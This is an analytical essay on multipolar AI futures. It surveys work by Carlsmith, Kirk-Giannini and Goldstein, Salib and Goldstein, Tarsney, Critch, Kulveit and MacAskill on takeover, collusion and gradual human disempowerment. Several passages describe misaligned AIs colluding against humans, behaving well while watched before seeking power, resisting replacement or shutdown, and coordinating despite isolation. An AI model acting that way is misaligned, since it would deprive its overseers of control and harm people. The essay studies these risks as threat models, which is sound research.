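How much is at stake in an AI transition depends on whether competition changes the competitors' values. Suppose again that there are four equal powers, and that each one's share of the future is worth 25 under good values and nothing under misaligned AI (the numbers are invented). If competition eventually gives all four the same values whatever they began with, a share will be worth as much after a disastrous transition as after a successful one. The long-run stakes of that transition are then zero, even if the winning values are wonderful, and anyone who wanted a better future would have to stop or redirect the competition. If patience and copying let the powers keep their values, the original shares persist and 25 is still at stake in each transition.

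The illustrative bound for a world of several powers was 0.35. If all evolutionary futures erased the starting values completely, the expected stakes would be at most 0.65 × 25, or about 16. But a future that nobody chose might still be shaped in many ways by who was there at the beginning, in which case the stakes would fall by less.

Selection can also raise the stakes. Suppose three of the four powers have good values and could keep them indefinitely alongside each other, but a misaligned AI with a simple goal would grow slightly faster than any of them. If the fourth power's transition goes well, the whole 100 is safe. If it goes badly, the AI takes over that power's quarter and, over thousands of years, outgrows the other three until they have almost nothing. The stakes of the fourth transition are then close to 100, just as they would be if one power were going to take everything. So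 whether selection raises or lowers the stakes of a transition depends on where the fastest-growing values come from. If they will eventually appear regardless, preventing one failure only delays them. But if they can come only from a failed transition, each power's future depends on all the others' transitions going well.

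## Whether humans survive among several powerful AIs

A balance between several powers protects humans only if humans, or AIs acting for them, hold some of the power. Carlsmith (2021) warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AIs could shut people out without any single AI taking over the world. No single person or institution rules the Earth today, yet chimpanzees have almost no control over what happens to them. Many AIs of similar ability could likewise compete, bargain and fight with one another while humans had no part in it. Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable AIs seek power that nobody meant them to have and also drive most scientific, technological and economic growth.

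Chimpanzees have survived, but they have no secure share of resources, because people can cut down their forest whenever they like. They also have no say in decisions, since what they want doesn't change what governments or logging companies do. Humans could lose some of these things and keep others. A pensioner in a dictatorship may live comfortably on her savings without any say in how the country is run, though she keeps the savings only as long as the dictator lets her.

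The argument for lower stakes requires more than human survival. If a million people lived safely on a reserve while AIs used the rest of the universe for something worthless, humanity would have survived but lost almost everything. The argument also requires that humans or their AIs have a share of the universe that others cannot take away, and enough control to decide how it is used.

### Ten chances instead of one

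The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, it has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned, so humans are almost certain to have some powerful allies.

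If each of *n* AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For ten AIs, that is about 65 per cent. But if all ten succeed or fail together, it is still 10 per cent. If the ten AIs run on only three different models, and copies of the same model are either all aligned or all misaligned, it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The probability therefore depends on the number of separate attempts at alignment, which may be much smaller than the number of AIs.

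The expected share of AI power on humanity's side is a tenth whether there is one AI or many. With one AI, humanity has a one in ten chance of having all the power on its side, and with many AIs it is almost certain to have a tenth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore works only if having a tenth of the power on their side makes humans much more than a tenth as safe as having all of it. They think it might, because a "critical mass" of aligned AIs could be enough to protect people. Even if most AIs are misaligned, humans might have influence as part of a coalition, as small states do.

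The size of the critical mass makes an enormous difference. The table gives the chance of reaching it with ten AIs.

| Aligned AIs that humans need | If each AI's alignment is independent | If all ten succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |

Humans are better off with ten independent AIs than with a single one if they need only one or two allies, but worse off if they need three or more. When protection takes a large coalition, correlation between the AIs is the only realistic way to get one, though people usually treat correlated failure as a danger of having similar AIs. With thousands of independent AIs, humans would almost certainly be safe if they needed the support of one in twenty, and almost certainly not if they needed one in five.

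### Why AIs may fail together

AI companies use similar methods and learn from one another within months. If the standard way of training an AI produces systems that behave well in tests but have other goals, most companies will build such systems at about the same time. Companies also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on faults along with abilities.

Behaviour can spread between competing companies' AI models without anyone intending to copy it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a personality that called itself Sydney and was moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting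 could then produce Sydney-like behaviour in other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

Correlated failure is also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes groups of AI agents in which a single unusual case can make every agent fail at once. Because the agents all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, the person supervising them sees what look like independent checks that agree. Adding more agents built on the same model would increase that person's confidence but add little safety.

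Even if all the AIs are misaligned, they may be rivals, for instance if each cares only about its own survival. Humans would then have no aligned AIs as allies, though they could perhaps play the AIs off against one another.

### Whether an aligned minority could protect anyone

Aligned AIs would have to be ready before an attack came. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this, which they use to predict whether one AI or several will survive. Let *A* be the time an attacker needs to prepare, *D* the time a defender needs, and *L* the defender's lag, meaning how much later it starts. The attack succeeds if

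*A* < *L* + *D*

The following two cases use some of the paper's illustrative numbers, treated as days. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the defender starts 15 days late, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack. If the defender starts 60 days late and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the attack comes before the defender has begun.

Aligned AIs may well start later than others. Making an AI safe can take extra money or time, or make it less capable, and Carlsmith expects this to put cautious developers at a disadvantage unless everyone agrees to accept these drawbacks. Protecting people is also harder than protecting software. An AI can keep copies of itself in many places and is immune to viruses that infect humans, so an attacker might kill everyone an aligned AI was guarding without harming the AI.

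In cyberattacks, a group's wealth may matter more than its size. If an attacker and a defender can each afford to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker will get in. If both can afford to find nearly every flaw, the defender can fix them and keep the attacker out. A rich minority of aligned AIs might therefore be able to defend itself where a poorer majority could not.

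Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that even a successful defence could leave humans as "civilian casualties" in a war between AIs, and that gambling on one AI might be safer if such wars were frequent enough. Suppose that one aligned AI out of ten is enough to protect humanity at first, but that wars between AIs then have a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity each century. The chance that humans are still alive starts at 65 per cent and after about 18,600 years drops below 10 per cent, the chance of surviving the gamble on one AI. After that, the gamble would have been better, assuming that a single aligned AI could prevent such wars for ever. The 1 per cent is invented, but any constant risk would eventually give the same result.

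### AIs that watch each other and AIs that collude

Rival AIs might protect people even if none of them cared about people. An AI that discovered another's plan to seize power could expose it, either for a reward or because it would lose out if the plan succeeded. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation would probably put less effort into finding flaws in its systems than many competing ones would, so its own AI could deceive it more easily.

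AIs with different goals may still have a common interest in disempowering humans, because each of them benefits if people can no longer switch it off or build new competitors. Carlsmith can imagine AIs with fairly different objectives communicating and coordinating against humanity, and he thinks copies of one system might coordinate far better than any group of people.

Suppose that two AIs have 30 units of resources each and humans have 40. If the AIs take what the humans have and split it equally, each gains 20. If one AI instead joins the humans against the other AI and they split the loser's 30 equally, it gains only 15. But the humans could offer their ally 25 of the 30, which is more than the 20 it would gain by betraying them. It would then do better by siding with the humans, provided it believes they will keep their promise.

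Humans may be at a disadvantage in making binding agreements. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* discusses programs that can read each other's code and so verify how the other will behave. The post is optimistic that such programs will help people cooperate, but AIs could also use the technique to make binding agreements with each other that harm humans. Nobody can inspect a human government in the same way, and governments change their policies after elections.

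METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated on a large scale. AIs with opposed goals would have more trouble trusting each other, but they might not need an agreement to seek power at around the same time. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI could behave well for years because it expected people to catch it if it misbehaved. If other AIs then caused enough disruption to weaken human institutions, it might decide to seek power too. One failure could set off many others in this way, even if the AIs had never communicated.

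### Making peace more profitable than war

Humans might be able to give AIs a reason to leave them alone. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this through private law. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI capable of long-term planning would have reason to resist, because replacement would prevent it from achieving its goals. Each side could therefore gain by permanently disabling the other.

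Salib and Goldstein represent this situation as a game. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by doing nothing. If the AIs do not attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by doing nothing. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of the AIs. Both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only if striking first is an advantage, which it would not be if defence were easy enough.

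Threatening to punish AIs would not help much, since they already expect people to shut them down. A simple promise not to shut them down would not help much either, because humans would lose about as much from it as the AIs would gain, and the AIs would have little reason to believe it.

Salib and Goldstein suggest allowing AIs to own property, make contracts and sue. Courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for the design of a vaccine, but not a contract in which AIs agreed not to destroy humanity, because after a breach there might be no courts. In their example of an ordinary sale, each party has a payoff of 1 without the exchange and 3 with it. If nobody enforces the deal, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying and the seller by taking the money without delivering, so neither bothers to trade. Contract law removes the reward for cheating,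 so both can trade and gain.

Unlike war, which can happen only once, trade can continue indefinitely. If we simply add the payoffs of the two games, peace is worth 3,000 plus 3 for every exchange. After 667 exchanges, that exceeds the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, and humans and AIs could make billions of exchanges. On this simple sum, attacking is still the best response to an attack, because it yields 1,000 instead of 0. Trade gives both sides a reason to keep a peace they expect to last, but it may not reassure a side that expects to be attacked soon.

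Trade also requires humans to have something that AIs want. AIs might be better than people at every kind of work and still gain by trading with them, because of comparative advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 repairs. The AI gives up 100 units of research for every repair it does itself, so it gains by paying a person the value of 10 units for each one. The person then earns the value of 50 units an hour, compared with the 1 unit they could produce by doing research.

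Comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. If someone can build a cheap repair robot, the price of a repair falls to the price of having the robot do it. People would still have to buy food, while AIs and robots might be bidding for the land and energy needed to produce it. Comparative advantage also explains only why trading is better than not trading, whereas an AI strong enough to take everything would be choosing between trade and theft. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs much more powerful than humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. Their proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human ability, within wide margins.

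Their model treats all AIs as one player. They defend this on the grounds that copies with identical goals could act as one, and that the first AGI might draw investment away from any others. But their argument may be weaker if there are many separate AIs. In the two-player game, an AI that destroys humanity loses all trade, but if there were other AIs to trade with, it would lose only its trade with humans. The other AIs might worry that it would betray them next, and might want strong property rights to protect what they own. That would help humans if the AIs thought that robbing people endangered everyone's property, but not if they were happy to protect only each other's. Human societies have often respected some people's property while seizing that of others.

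Carlsmith briefly considers a truce in which humans share power with AIs they can no longer remove, perhaps because removing them would mean shutting down the internet. He doubts it would last, because AIs with long-term goals would still have reason to want more power and plenty of time to look for opportunities.

### When absolute power is out of reach

People who fear that AIs will turn on humans often start from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) tests this claim mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a larger set of possible outcomes, including gambles between them. If one option includes everything another offers and more, an agent has reason to prefer it whatever its goals. But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can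 predict the agent's choice in every case.

His proof uses two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should rule out the bad one, which gives it a 100 per cent chance of being satisfied instead of 92 per cent. An agent that wants only one of the ten should make that one more likely, which gives it a 25 per cent chance instead of 11. Someone who didn't know what the agent wanted therefore couldn't predict its choice by asking which option was more powerful.

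Nearly every agent would find absolute power attractive, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can always choose its favourite. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is a better guide to the behaviour of an AI that could take over the world than to that of an AI in a complex multipolar world. In a multipolar world, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, as a politician gives up a quiet private life.

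Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 1 if it seizes power, 0 if it tries and fails, and *s* if it never tries. It does better on average by trying if its chance of success is greater than *s*. If *s* is 0.3, an AI with no serious rivals and an 80 per cent chance of success would try, but one of ten equally powerful AIs, with a 5 per cent chance, would not. If *s* is only 0.01, so that an AI gets almost nothing by staying peaceful, it would try in both cases.

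This argument offers some reassurance about a single AI trying to take over the world. It is less reassuring about coalitions, because several AIs together may have a good chance of gaining the near-absolute power over humans that none of them could win alone. Tarsney also claims only that we can learn relatively little about AIs in such a world from the usefulness of power, so they may still seek power for other reasons.

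### Production that no longer serves people

Humans could also lose everything without any AI or group of AIs planning it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts, as wars and economies do. In an economy, for example, if one firm refuses to cut costs, another takes over its customers and the cost-cutting continues.

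In one of his stories, companies buy AI tools that help managers make decisions. The tools work so well that they replace the managers and then most of the other staff. Automated companies can negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, so they increasingly do business with one another. Companies that supply materials, buildings, electricity and manufactured parts eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. For a while people enjoy cheap and plentiful goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court or a regulator that anything is wrong. By the time people realise that the companies are no longer working for them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies go on using up things that people need and machines do not, such as clean water and farmland, until nobody can survive.

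An obvious objection is the strategy-stealing argument applied to companies. Suppose one of these companies has an aligned AI, which does exactly what the shareholders want. The company can be as automated and efficient as the others and trade with them on the same terms, but spend its profits on the shareholders. It is hard to see why competition would force the company to harm its shareholders.

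The objection shows that competition alone would not produce the outcome in Critch's story. Either many of the AIs must also be misaligned, or the harm must fall on something that no owner has enough reason to protect. A company with a perfectly loyal AI might still pollute the air, since its shareholders suffer only a tiny part of the damage. Human companies already do this, and governments try to stop them. The objection also applies only to shareholders, so people who own nothing would depend on the generosity of owners or the power of their governments.

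### Losing influence by degrees

Kulveit and colleagues explain how governments might fail to provide that protection. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today mainly because these systems need people to function. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but they can do so partly because others need their work.

The argument begins with the economy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI can do nearly all these jobs better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers or careful human supervision will lose business to firms that do not. Workers will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear,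 which will make replacing them more attractive. Wages may rise at first, while some tasks still need people, and then collapse. As ordinary people's share of the money shrinks, businesses will have less reason to make what those people want.

Culture could also drift in ways that harm people. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so those that ruined every community that adopted them tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs write, spread and select much of what people read and watch, an idea could flourish because it suits AIs, even if it harms people. AIs could also test vast numbers of messages to find the ones people cannot resist, and societies might not have time to learn to defend themselves.

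States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state with an automated economy to a "rentier state", which gets its income from a resource such as oil and so has less need to please its citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove another restraint on governments, since they would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments would have strong reasons to adopt them, because a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals.

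Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a system that still serves people to correct the others can backfire. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend for everything on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence politics and public opinion to obtain laws that let them automate even more.

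The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but matter less and less. Suppose humans and AIs start with equal incomes, and human income grows at 2 per cent a year while AI income grows at 10 per cent. After 50 years, people are 2.7 times richer, but their share of income has fallen from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot get what they need to live, because AIs outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it profitable to maintain the supply chains that feed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path, from losing jobs to being unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after AI was in use, by managing how society adopts it and making sure that people's needs are met.

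Kulveit and colleagues do not think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this, because every system could do its job as instructed while the economy and the state gradually stopped serving people's wishes. But they may underestimate how much aligned AI would help. If most people had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had votes, savings and jobs. Their argument is most convincing if AI serves mainly companies and governments, or if people ignore the warning because each gains by adopting AI whatever the others do.

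The comparison with oil states is also not entirely discouraging, because Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has stayed one, while saving much of the money for its citizens. If strong institutions already exist when the wealth arrives, people may keep their political influence even though the state no longer needs their taxes. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, staff its army and do most of its work. There has not yet been a democracy that didn't need its people for anything, so we don't know whether one would survive.

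People might also refuse to go along with it. Carlsmith notes that many countries have limited nuclear power, human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, although judging by incentives alone, one might have expected much wider use. But it would be harder to build a movement against a process that made most people richer every year than against nuclear accidents or cloned babies.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose their power. This is a gap in the argument, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might strike, riot or elect a government that shut down data centres. AI development could stall if they did so before machines could maintain the power grid and chip factories alone. But the revolt would have to succeed in every major power, because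 development would continue wherever it failed.

Having several powers makes gradual disempowerment harder to stop. A singleton that wanted to keep people in charge could require it, whereas competing states would need an agreement, or each would have to accept the disadvantage on its own. That disadvantage may be small in peacetime, when very slightly slower growth would take thousands of years to matter. But in a war between automated armies, waiting ten minutes for a person to approve each decision could mean defeat, and a government that feared such a war might give up human control long before one began.

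## What is lost when other values hold part of the future

Even if humans keep a secure share of the future, other powers will use the rest for their own purposes. How much is lost, judged by one set of values, depends on how quickly value rises with resources and on what the other powers do with theirs.

### What a tenth is worth

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series that includes two essays with Fin Moorhouse, uses gambles to define what it means for a future to have 10 per cent of the possible value. Extinction counts as 0, and one of the best futures humanity could feasibly achieve counts as 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

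If value is proportional to resources, someone who holds a tenth of all resources while the rest goes to waste loses 90 per cent of the possible value. The loss is far smaller if value rises with the logarithm of resources. If the total is 10²⁰ units and a single unit is worth nothing, the whole is worth 20 (log₁₀ 10²⁰) and a tenth is worth 19, or 95 per cent as much. Someone who valued resources this way would rather keep a safe tenth than take a 94 per cent chance of controlling everything and a 6 per cent chance of extinction.

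| Share of all resources | Linear value | Square root | Logarithm (10²⁰ units) | Bounded, with one galaxy enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 50% | 71% | 98% | 100% |
| A tenth | 10% | 32% | 95% | 100% |
| A thousandth | 0.1% | 3% | 85% | 100% |
| One galaxy in 20 billion | 0.000000005% | 0.0007% | 48% | 100% |

The last row uses MacAskill's figure of 20 billion galaxies that people could still affect. On a linear view, filling the Milky Way with an ideal society achieves almost none of what is possible. The logarithmic column depends on the choice of unit. If the total were only 10⁵ units, a tenth of them would be worth 80 per cent as much as the whole.

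On a bounded view, value can't rise above some maximum, however many resources go into it. A small share of resources is then enough only if the maximum applies to what our civilisation adds. If it applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already contains a million times as much good as we could ever create, then our whole contribution covers a tiny stretch of the curve relating resources to value. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so a tenth of the resources adds about a tenth of the value we could create, as on a linear view.

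Linear views have a further attraction for philosophers. MacAskill points out that, at large scales, only linear views make the value of what happens in one place independent of what happens elsewhere. On any other view, whether creating a happy society here is worthwhile could depend on how many happy societies exist in galaxies nobody will ever visit.

A loss of 90 per cent is measured against the best feasible future, not the present. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value would be barren. It might have far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

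### When bad things count for more

In the table, the other powers produce nothing, good or bad. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of all resources produces good things, 89 per cent produces nothing of value and 1 per cent produces suffering. If a unit of resources spent on suffering does ten times as much harm as a unit well spent does good, the total is zero. If it does four times as much, 6 per cent of the possible value remains. The shares are invented, but the weights of ten and four are the two ends of MacAskill's rough estimate of how much more bad things should count, given how unsure we are about ethics.

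Some bounded views are even more sensitive to bad things. Suppose that the value of good things levels off at 1, the disvalue of bad things levels off at −1, and the two are calculated separately and then added. A civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily reach both limits, leaving a total of zero. On a natural way of modelling this, MacAskill finds that a future loses more than half its potential value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things. With about 10²² star systems within reach, that is roughly one system. People with such a view might need very little territory and still lose most of what they hoped for if a cruel power held one star system.

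If we subtract the bad things from the good before applying the limit, a small amount of cruelty reduces the value of the future only slightly. Holding a tenth of the future can then be almost as good as holding all of it. MacAskill thinks that only a narrow range of views work this way and that they face serious problems.

The other powers may also do some good. If a fraction *s* of the future goes to the best use, and the rest yields a fraction *k* as much per unit, a linear view gives the whole future a value of

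*s* + (1 − *s*)*k*

If *s* is 0.1, the total is 0.55 when *k* is 0.5 but only about 0.11 when *k* is 0.01. The total for people who share the universe with others therefore depends heavily on *k*.

MacAskill expects *k* to be low for most pairs of values, because the best uses of resources may be many times better than good ones. He and Moorhouse illustrate this by multiplying several factors together, such as how happy people are, how free they are and whether they are the right kind of beings. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.02. If value works this way, people who agree with us about five of the six factors may still waste nearly all of their share of the future.

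### Whether the others would come to agree

If everyone eventually came to want the same things, *k* would be close to 1. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would find the correct view of what makes the future good and then act on it. For that to happen, they would have to want what is good, whatever it turns out to be. Someone lacks this motive if she fights poverty because she cares about the poor and wouldn't change course if she learned that something else mattered more.

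There are reasonable arguments for expecting people to come to agree about values. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that human brains are very similar, and that people's morals have converged a lot even though modern life is very different from the conditions humans evolved in. Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, and let people consider arguments that would otherwise take them millions of years. And once people have everything they want for themselves, most of their spending might go towards doing good, even if they care about it only slightly.

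Perhaps the most powerful argument is that goodness may be a property that conscious beings encounter directly in their best experiences. If so, having such an experience would incline anyone to believe that it is good, and humans, aliens and AIs could start with entirely different values and still come to the same conclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident of it. The best experiences might also be so strange that nobody alive today could have them without becoming a different kind of being.

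They give less weight to present agreement. People who disagree about what finally matters can all favour health, because it helps with almost any goal. Their disagreement will show once they have the power to pursue exactly what they value, and the outcomes they seek will differ more the further they pursue them. One person might then want minds in an unbroken state of bliss, with hardly any desires left, while another wants minds whose many desires come true.

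Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. We judge moral progress by modern values, so we should expect history to seem to have moved towards them. Much of that progress also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens, of which humans slaughter about 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

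The evidence on wealth is discouraging too. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent return would bring in $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. A person with billions of times today's wealth might find new selfish uses for it, such as making a thousand happy copies of himself or owning more galaxies than a rival.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that wide convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. Suppose first that moral realism is true, meaning that some things are good independently of what anyone thinks. People might then discover the same truth, but most would probably find it strange and demanding. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If so, people who suspect that the truth would demand a lot of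 them have a reason not to look for it. If not, people could learn the truth and carry on as before, like those who accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

If moral realism is false, there is no single moral truth for people to converge on. The simplest alternative is that the good is whatever a person prefers, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, the good is what each person would prefer after ideal reflection, but people would reflect in different ways. They would have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments to find persuasive and how far to move from their present values. Even two people who became utilitarians, aiming only at the greatest total happiness, would agree only if they chose the same kind of happiness from an enormous range of possible experiences. If that choice is just a matter of preference, there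 is little reason to expect them to make the same one.

### How far humans differ from one another

Many people who worry about misaligned AI assume that humans have broadly similar values and that AIs might not share them. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the usual argument for fearing AIs' values also applies to other people's values.

In the version he takes from Yudkowsky, two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but lead to very different worlds when someone pursues them to the limit. A utilitarian and a religious believer both say we should give to charity and not rob the poor. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with creatures on pleasure-giving drugs, and the believer might fill it with people singing hymns. An AI that had learned something close to human values might therefore produce a world that humans found worthless.

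This argument also applies to humans, who have a jumble of motives too and resolve the conflicts between them in different ways. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians whose definitions of perfect pleasure differ slightly, so that each group sees the others' universe as almost a complete waste. Yudkowsky gives the loss of boredom as an example of a small change that would ruin the future, because people might then repeat one ideal experience for ever, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be perfectly happy with that.

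Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would do much better with the universe than an AI that made paperclips, and he doesn't accept that every person's values are worthless to every other. But he considers the claim that humans would agree closely enough after reflection to be a substantial empirical one, so far undefended. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more plausible that nearly all minds would converge, or nearly none, than that humans would converge only with each other. Shared human nature is too vague to lead people to the same narrow target, and any arguments or experiences strong enough to do so would probably work on AIs too.

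A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if people with different values were such a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong. A larger population also brings more inventors and trading partners, and what most people want barely interferes with what their neighbours want. This is a good reply to anyone who sees every new person or AI as a danger, but it is less reassuring about dividing the stars, because the supply is limited and a star that a neighbour uses for something worthless can't be used again.

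Carlsmith traces much of the problem to imagining any one agent with total control. People have never had to find out what their neighbours would do as absolute rulers. Still, he warns that several powers are not enough, because AIs that want to make staples and AIs that want to make thumbtacks can keep one another in check forever without making anything worthwhile.

### Trading across moral views

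Powers that never agree may still gain from moral trade. In an example from Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. By each person's standards, the gain is worth the small sacrifice.

The stakes are much higher in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013). Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the pain, whereas animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of building the first AGI and taking over the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, so the race is worth 50 to each group on average. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals,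 starting with insects and others the ecologists care about least. They could keep a few of each kind and replace some animals with robots that don't feel pain. If this is worth 60 to both groups, both should prefer it to the race.

The compromise works because the two groups care most about different things. It also depends on how strong each group is. If the welfarists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would reject 60 and hold out for more than 80. Tomasik accepts that bargains like this favour the powerful.

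The gains from trade can be very large if one party wants something small or local. Most people might be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could then take our galaxy and leave the other 20 billion to the utilitarians. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that both would get nearly everything they wanted. People might also trade because some care more about the near future, or because some are more willing to risk sending ships to a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy.

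Trade does little for rivals who both have linear values and want different things from the same resources. If one group wants the universe full of one kind of pleasure and the other wants a second kind, an equal split gives each half the maximum value. Each would get the same on average from an even gamble for everything, so the only gain from splitting is that nobody has to fight. An agent whose value rises with the square of its resources would refuse to split them, because an equal split gives it a quarter of the maximum, while a coin toss for everything gives it half on average.

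Rivals whose values are linear in resources can gain from trade only if some hybrid satisfies both, such as a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each of two equal parties gets, from 50 to 100. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid close to ideal for a hundred different value systems, which probably does not exist. Parties with similar interests may gain least. For example, two religious groups who want to devote the same galaxies to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

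Linear values may also be common among those who control the future. Wealthy people soon satisfy their wants that have diminishing returns, and after that their linear wants guide their spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand had the right altruistic values, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those with linear values of any sort.

Bargains also need trust. Ord distinguishes between trusting someone to keep a promise and trusting that they wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. AI may help with the first through contracts that nobody can break. It is less clear how AI would help with the second, since even Paul can't easily know whether he would have given up meat without Victoria's offer.

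Distance makes all this harder. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, is 110 million light-years across. If its inhabitants sent delegates to a congress at the centre and waited for the decisions to come back, a single round would take 110 million years. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first ships leave. The parties could take separate regions, or they could put an agreed mixture of values on every ship, so that every faction had members in each galaxy to watch the others.

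### Goods that everyone values a little

Rivals with linear values can gain much more from each other if they also share a weak preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", its name for whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Each person values a galaxy of self-simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

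If each person chooses separately, they all choose self-simulations, and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, each worth a thousandth to every person, so each person gets 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though no one has become less selfish. In general, when *n* people each value their private projects *r* times as much as the shared good, switching together multiplies the value each gets by *n*/*r*.

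The obstacle is that each person does better still if only the others switch. Someone who keeps their galaxy for self-simulations while everyone else makes consensium gets almost exactly 1,001 instead of 1,000. Governments normally deal with this by taxing people to pay for such goods. Forethought hoped at first that AI would make voluntary contracts work as well, but found the problem surprisingly hard to solve. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and couldn't be asked to pay for it. The essay concludes that power should be widely distributed, under governments able to tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

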